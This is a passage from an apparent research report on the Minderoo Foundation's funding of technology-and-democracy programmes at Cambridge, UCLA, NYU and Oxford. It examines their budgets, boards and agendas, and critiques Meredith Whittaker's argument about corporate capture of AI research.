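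This work is the most practical form of the network's "empowering workers" theme. It also resembles the foundation's original plan to campaign on the academics' ideas, except that here the academics did some of the campaigning themselves. Employers could reasonably ask whether a centre that helps unions with a bill can also give neutral evidence on it. The centre would presumably answer that it never claimed to be neutral about power. It was quite open in its annual reports about which side it was helping.

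### Links with the other centres

The foundation said a lot about a global network, but the Cambridge centre's early reports contain little joint work with the other four programmes. The closest example is *The Cost of Convenience*, a collection about technology's effects on the environment. The centre held an international workshop with more than 35 participants, from countries including Australia, Singapore, Germany and Brazil. It then published 12 short "provocations" by academics "from Perth to Calgary", in the style of a homemade magazine. The centre did not name the Perth contributor in its annual report or mention the UWA lab in connection with the project, so someone in Perth may simply have answered an open call.

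Powles's seat on the advisory board in 2022 was a firmer connection. The centre's annual report that year also had a section on the Tech Impact Network, which described the centre as the network's first member. The next two annual reports do not mention the network. The many partnerships they describe are with British universities, European consortia, unions and the Red Cross. According to the 2020 job advertisement, executive directors were supposed to maintain relations with the network's other members, so the founders had expected more contact with the network than this.

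### Who sits on the board, and what it can do

In spring 2022, Naughton chaired the nine-member advisory board. Several members were from Cambridge, including Connor, Runciman and the economist Diane Coyle. Emily Bell of Columbia University and Richard Danbury of City University came from journalism. Two members had direct links to the donor's programme: Powles, who still ran the foundation's lab in Perth, and Sarah Wynn-Williams, chief executive of Frontier Technology at the foundation.

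A year later the list had shrunk to seven names, and neither Powles nor anyone from the foundation was on it. The foundation was represented again in the 2023–24 report, this time by Emma McDonald. She is a lawyer who had been director of public affairs at the Australian Broadcasting Corporation and an adviser to a cabinet minister, useful experience for a centre that wants to change media and technology law.

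The board seems to advise the staff, who make the decisions. In 2020 the university expected the executive director to work closely with the advisory committee, but gave the director day-to-day responsibility for recruitment and research programmes. By 2025 a deputy director had those duties, under Neff's supervision. A donor with one of the board's seven seats could not have outvoted the academics even if the board had voted on research.

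The timing of McDonald's seat matters more, because McDonald ran Impact Missions, the part of the foundation that later took on AI, and joined the board as the first five years of money were running out. A board member who may also have a say in renewing the grant will be listened to even without a vote. However, the police audit and most of the work on the Online Safety Bill took place before or during the year when the foundation had no seat, and the centre's subjects did not noticeably change when the foundation returned to the board.

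The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy calls itself "an independent team of academic researchers". This fairly describes who runs the research but is less informative about how it is funded.

### How much came from Minderoo

The foundation paid the centre £800,000 in the year to March 2023. Five payments of that size would make a first gift of about £4 million, though the foundation may have paid different amounts in other years.

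| Year to March 2023 | Amount |
|---|---:|
| Brought forward from the previous year | £369,876 |
| Minderoo Foundation | £800,000 |
| Red Cross | £105,000 |
| Bank interest | £7,570 |
| Spending | £692,548 |
| Left at the end of the year | £589,899 |

The foundation therefore supplied 88 per cent of that year's new income. About 94 per cent of the spending was on staff, so in practice Minderoo was paying for people's jobs. But the centre finished the year with enough money left for about ten more months, which would give it time to look for other funding if it fell out with its donor.

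The centre was already looking for other funders. The International Committee of the Red Cross paid for research on how digital technology affects humanitarian aid. The European Union's Horizon programme funded AI4TRUST, a group of 17 organisations building tools against disinformation, and Britain's Economic and Social Research Council funded the Digital Good Network, which the centre joined. By March 2024 the Red Cross and European projects each had a full-time researcher at the centre. The Minderoo Foundation's share of the centre's income had probably fallen, but the centre left accounts out of that year's report.

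These grants did not replace the core funding. In March 2025 the university advertised for a deputy director at £68,529 a year, with money for the post only until 31 October 2025, according to the University of Cambridge's *Deputy Director/Principal Research Associate (Fixed Term)* (2025). The university explained that the post relied on "finite funds" outside its general revenues. The centre was still operating in July 2026, so it must have found other money, made its savings last longer or received an extension.

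### The 2026 gift and the move towards business

On 20 July 2026 the centre joined the Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership (CISL), which works with a global network of business leaders and policymakers. The foundation backed the move with £3 million over three years, according to CISL (2026). At £1 million a year, this is more than the foundation paid in 2022–23, before allowing for inflation. The funding came three years after the foundation left technology out of its main areas of focus. Neff still runs the centre but is now also a professor at Queen Mary University of London.

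The announcement opened with the aim of helping businesses "navigate the AI transition". In 2021 Neff talked about resetting the relationship between technology and democracy and reclaiming the internet for civil society. In 2026 she wanted AI to "deliver benefits for people, society and the planet", an aim general enough for almost any technology company to state.

The centre's tone has only partly changed. In May 2024 its homepage still described a team "radically rethinking the power relationships" between technology, society and the planet. A later version describes a team "working to address the most pressing challenges" in governing technology. This is close to the original mission statement from 2020, in which the centre promised evidence on "the most pressing challenges in the technology ecosystem". The centre still warns on its homepage that the uncontrolled power of technology companies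 threatens democracy and the natural environment. Its language was therefore most radical in the middle years, and it has since partly returned to its original academic tone.

Businesses outside the technology industry could be useful allies for a centre that has spent years asking for regulation. A manufacturer or a bank that buys AI from a handful of suppliers, for example, may want those suppliers under tighter control. The centre had also been inviting companies to its workshops since 2021. The danger is that companies will want advice on adopting AI, and that a centre inside an institute built around business leaders will find this easier to provide than research that embarrasses them. The institute's announcement did not name the businesses it had in mind. If they include companies that sell AI, the centre will have entered the kind of relationship that the foundation set up the network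 to avoid.

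## The programmes at UCLA, New York University and Oxford

The foundation funded new centres in Perth and Cambridge. At UCLA and New York University (NYU) it backed scholars who already ran research centres, and at Oxford it paid for a competition for small grants.

### Search engines and content moderators

Safiya Noble and Sarah Roberts, the founders of the UCLA center, had both done their best-known research before the foundation chose them.

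Noble spent 15 years in advertising and marketing before studying library and information science. Her book *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) is about racist and sexist bias in commercial search engines. Her evidence included search engines associating women from ethnic minorities with pornography, according to *Center for Critical Internet Inquiry*, a profile on the conservative site InfluenceWatch that is critical of her work. Such results can appear without anyone at a search company intending them, because the software ranks pages partly by what people link to and click on, so demeaning pages can rise if they are popular. The company also sells advertising alongside the results. Noble argues that the company cannot present the results as neutral, even if the bias comes from the public, because it designs the ranking and earns money from it.

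Roberts studied content moderators and coined the term "commercial content moderation" for their work, as the UCLA School of Education and Information Studies' *UCLA Center for Critical Internet Inquiry Collaborates with Archewell Foundation* records. In 2017, a year after joining UCLA, she held what may have been the first national research conference on the subject. She then received a Carnegie fellowship to study moderators' working conditions and mental health, according to the student newspaper, the Daily Bruin (2018). Her book *Behind the Screen* came out in 2019. Roberts had been working on content moderation for years when the foundation used it as its example of invisible labour.

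### Did the money change the agenda?

The center had a written agenda nine months before the Minderoo award. In November 2019 the Knight Foundation, an American funder of journalism and media research, included the center in a US$3.5 million round of research funding. Roberts and Noble (2019) listed their subjects at the time: content moderation, racial and gender harassment, consumer protection, the effects of platforms on vulnerable groups, and always-on devices that make predictions about their users. They also wrote about "technological redlining", the unequal treatment of communities by automated systems. The term comes from redlining, American lenders' practice of refusing mortgages in Black neighbourhoods.

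In August 2020 the foundation gave the center US$2.9 million, about a fifth of the money for the whole network. The new Minderoo Initiative on Technology and Power was to study the harms of platforms, predictive technologies and advertising-driven content, along with the work of digital labourers. Nearly all of these topics were already in the 2019 statement, so the grant seems to have expanded the agenda without changing it much.

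The founders' language became more radical. In 2019 they wanted the center to be a bridge between academics, policymakers, the public and "engaged industry personnel". At the launch of the initiative, Noble said that "abolitionist and restorative interventions must be considered", as MyNewsLA reported, and Roberts warned of the risks if the power of big technology continued "unabated". The donor may have welcomed this change but probably didn't cause it. The launch came during the summer of protests after the murder of George Floyd, and Roberts referred to a "social reckoning toward justice and equity". The 2019 statement was also already hostile to value-free research on technology as an idea.

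The clearest addition was the arts. UCLA's award notice promised "culture-shifting work", which suited the network's theme of reimagining technology and had no counterpart in the 2019 list. But when the center appointed the filmmaker Oge Egbuonu as its first storyteller-in-residence in March 2021, Noble thanked a different funder, the Omidyar Network, according to the UCLA School of Education and Information Studies' *UCLA Center for Critical Internet Inquiry Welcomes Oge Egbuonu as Artistic Director*. The Omidyar Network's money comes from Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, so the center's art programme depended on a technology fortune even though Minderoo's network was set up to avoid the industry's money.

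### What the award paid for

UCLA promised "a hub of research" in its announcement but gave no budget or end date, and it is not clear how the center divided the money between staff, fellows, events and publications. Other funders supported several of its visible activities. The Luce Foundation supported its first graduate fellows, who went on to postdoctoral posts at Stanford and Michigan. The Archewell Foundation, the charity of the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, donated to its research and programmes in January 2021. The Ford Foundation then gave US$400,000 in core support for the two years to September 2023.

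Spread over the network's five years, the Minderoo award would come to US$580,000 a year, compared with US$200,000 from Ford. Other funders were covering the fellowships and the residency, so it is reasonable to guess that Minderoo's money went to salaries and general running costs. Around the time of the award, the center recruited a council of outside scholars, artists and activists. From March 2021 it co-presented a yearlong series of events on Black women and technology. The UCLA School of Education and Information Studies announced the series but did not mention Minderoo in the summary.

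The UCLA center had at least six funders between 2019 and 2023, while Cambridge relied mainly on the Minderoo Foundation. UCLA was therefore in a stronger position and could probably have survived a quarrel with any one funder, although losing Minderoo would have done the most harm.

### Two centers at UCLA

Noble later founded a second center, the Center on Race & Digital Justice, but remained co-director of the Minderoo initiative at the original center, according to the UCLA Center for Critical Internet Inquiry. Roberts is the original center's faculty director. Vanessa Rhinesmith, previously its executive director, took the same post at Noble's new center and administered the Archewell partnership, InfluenceWatch reported. The new center therefore took on some of the original's management and perhaps a donor relationship, but there is no sign that it received Minderoo money.

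It is also unclear when that money ran out. The network's five years would have ended in 2025, but Noble's own website and UCLA Gender Studies' *Sarah T. Roberts* still listed the co-directorship in 2026. Those profiles may have been out of date, or the title may have outlasted the grant. By July 2026 the home page of the UCLA Center for Critical Internet Inquiry had shrunk to a sentence about a "community of scholars" and a contact address, with no mention of the foundation. In October 2026 Roberts was still speaking publicly about power, geopolitics and economics on the internet, in UCLA Newsroom's *Midterms, AI and the battle for digital control*.

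By June 2026, Noble's center had become the Center on Resilience & Digital Justice. It had also won a two-year state grant of US$300,000 with UCLA DataX, the university's data research initiative, which Noble also directs. The grant pays for an undergraduate minor in public interest technology, routes into the subject for community college students, and a certificate for working adults, according to UCLA DataX's *UCLA Awarded $300,000 State Grant to Launch Public Interest Technology Pathways* (2026). The organisers expect to reach about 300 UCLA students and 50 professionals at first.

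California awarded this grant under a programme for building a resilient workforce, and Noble's team has to deliver particular courses in return. In 2020, by contrast, she called the Minderoo award a gift and hoped for more such investments to help with "change and repair". Her center still describes its purpose as accountability and repair, but a teaching grant worth US$150,000 a year can't replace a large award for critical research.

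### The professorship at New York University

The Minderoo Initiative on Technology and Society is the hardest of the five programmes to describe, and its best-documented part is a professorship. In 2021 Meredith Whittaker was Minderoo Research Professor at NYU and faculty director of the AI Now Institute, according to the OECD's *Meredith Whittaker*. She founded AI Now with Kate Crawford in 2017 to study the social effects of AI. Before NYU she worked at Google for more than a decade, and she was a central organiser of the Google Walkout, a staff protest in 2018.

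The foundation also funded AI Now. InfluenceWatch listed the foundation among the institute's past funders as of June 2024, but it is unclear whether this grant and the NYU initiative were the same thing. The initiative's budget is also uncertain. If Cambridge received about £4 million, the awards to Perth, Los Angeles and Cambridge left an estimated A$4 million or so of the original A$20 million for New York and Oxford together, which would be enough for a professor and a small team.

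Whittaker was an obvious choice for a funder worried about industry capture, because she had worked in the industry and had publicly opposed her employer. She already held these views, and a named professorship could give her a salary and a university post from which to argue for them.

### Whittaker's account of capture

*The Steep Cost of Capture* (Whittaker, 2021), a six-page essay in the magazine *interactions*, is the result that best fits the foundation's original purpose. Fiona David had complained at the launch that companies were too close to the research. Whittaker explained why AI research in particular was so exposed to corporate influence.

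She argues that the celebrated AI advances of the 2010s came mainly from huge amounts of data and computing power, which a few large companies controlled, and not from fundamental scientific breakthroughs. Academics who wanted to work on modern AI therefore needed those companies' resources, which gave the companies influence over universities and the direction of the field. The companies could also affect what the public knew about AI while their products were changing people's lives.

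Whittaker then compared the companies with the US military during the Cold War, which had shaped academic research and punished dissenters. Her sources include the case of a critic of the "Star Wars" missile defence programme whom the army accused of falsifying credentials. For the technology industry, she cited a report that Google had told its scientists to "strike a positive tone". She thought that companies under pressure from regulators were trying to sideline critics in much the same way, and that communities and policymakers would lose the knowledge they needed most. According to the blog post *The steep cost of capture* (2025), she advised academics and technology workers to name this bias and criticise it openly.

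The first step is debatable, because Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and many people would call that a breakthrough. This barely weakens the rest of the argument, since it came from one of the companies she was worried about. The Cold War comparison is weaker. A government can classify research and withdraw security clearances, which companies can't do, and military money also paid for a great deal of good basic science, including the early internet. The essay makes a plausible case that dependence creates pressure, but a few examples of retaliation cannot show how often researchers give in to it.

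Researchers can now download powerful models and study them without asking the developer. In a paper for *Nature*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) accepted that open AI allows some oversight and experimentation, but found that openness alone does not change the concentration of power. Downloading a model does not give a university the computing power to build a rival. The idea of capture has also spread to neighbouring fields. *Capital and CHI* (2025) cites Whittaker's essay and applies a theory of "technological capture" to research on how people interact with computers.

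If capture works through data and computing power, as she argues, the foundation's A$20 million across five universities does very little to prevent it. A donor outside the industry can pay scholars' salaries so that they don't depend on the companies for grants and jobs, but those scholars still have to rely on the companies' machines. A foundation can therefore protect people who study AI as a business or a workplace, as Roberts does, far more easily than people who want to build it.

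The problem was common and affected AI Now too. Its past funders include Microsoft Research and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, although it now refuses money from companies whose products it examines. The institute says that no funder, past or present, dictates its research areas or findings, but this does not address a funder's choice of whom to support. It also calls its research "unflinching", the word David had used for the scholars the foundation wanted to support.

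### After Whittaker

Whittaker left NYU, served as senior adviser on AI to the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer regulator, and became president of Signal, the non-profit behind the encrypted messaging app, according to the Wheeler Centre's *Meredith Whittaker*. It is not clear whether NYU appointed another Minderoo Research Professor or when the initiative closed.

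AI Now continued after the foundation's support ended. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West run it, and Whittaker is its chief adviser. By mid-2024 its funders were the Open Society Foundations, Ford, Mozilla, the Omidyar Network and Luminate, another philanthropy that Omidyar founded. It has moved further into campaigning. The institute reported that in October 2026 it hosted a "People's AI Assembly" with the media organisation More Perfect Union, where New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, discussed the expansion of data centres. Mamdani backed a major extension of New York's moratorium on building them.

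### Oxford's open competition

Oxford's programme had no star professor. The Minderoo-Oxford Challenge Fund in AI Governance belonged to the university's new Institute for Ethics in AI, which planned to bring humanities scholars together with developers and users of AI in "academia, business and government", as the University of Oxford put it. TORCH, the university's humanities research centre, ran the competition. TORCH's *AI Governance Fund* set out the terms for a round that closed in May 2022:

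| Grant | Maximum | Length of project |
|---|---:|---|
| Micro, mainly for students | £500 | Up to 6 months |
| Small | £3,000 | Up to 12 months |
| Medium | £10,000 | Up to 24 months |
| Large | £25,000 | 24 months or more |

Undergraduates could apply with a statement of support from a tutor, and applicants could bring in partners from outside the university. Eligible projects included experimental book clubs, prototypes, exhibitions, comedy and dance, as well as projects that helped affected communities take part in making policy. A committee judged each bid on its fit with the fund's vision, its audience, its likely legacy, and how realistic its budget and timetable were. Applicants had to say exactly whom they wanted to reach, because "a general public audience is too broad".

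The fund had made awards by then, and the call linked to examples without naming them. It is therefore unclear which projects won, how much the fund spent in total and how many later rounds it held. The list of eligible activities is good evidence of what the organisers wanted to fund, but it does not reliably show what work resulted.

An open call gives a donor less control over the people it funds than funding a centre does. The foundation selected two scholars with well-known views at UCLA, whereas a student unknown to the foundation could win a grant at Oxford. The Oxford committee followed the university's rules, though the call does not name its members. The grants there were too small for anyone's career to depend on them. The £800,000 that Cambridge received in one year would have paid for 32 of Oxford's largest grants.

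The donor's ideas were more visible in the Oxford call than in almost anything the Cambridge centre published. Every project had to advance at least one of the network's three themes, and the wording expressed a position on each. Under "Reimagine tech", TORCH invited work that went beyond "'fixing' fundamentally oppressive technologies". A historian who suspected that some of these technologies were useful and needed only modest repair could still apply, but would have struggled to show a fit with the fund's vision.

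Small grants also have fewer lasting results. A £25,000 award spread over two years would not pay a full-time researcher, so the fund could support an exhibition or a pilot study but not the years of work behind Roberts's book on moderators. The fund suited the network's most loosely defined theme, where a cheap experiment might produce an idea that no centre would have planned. It was much less suitable for changing the law, which was supposed to be the network's main purpose.
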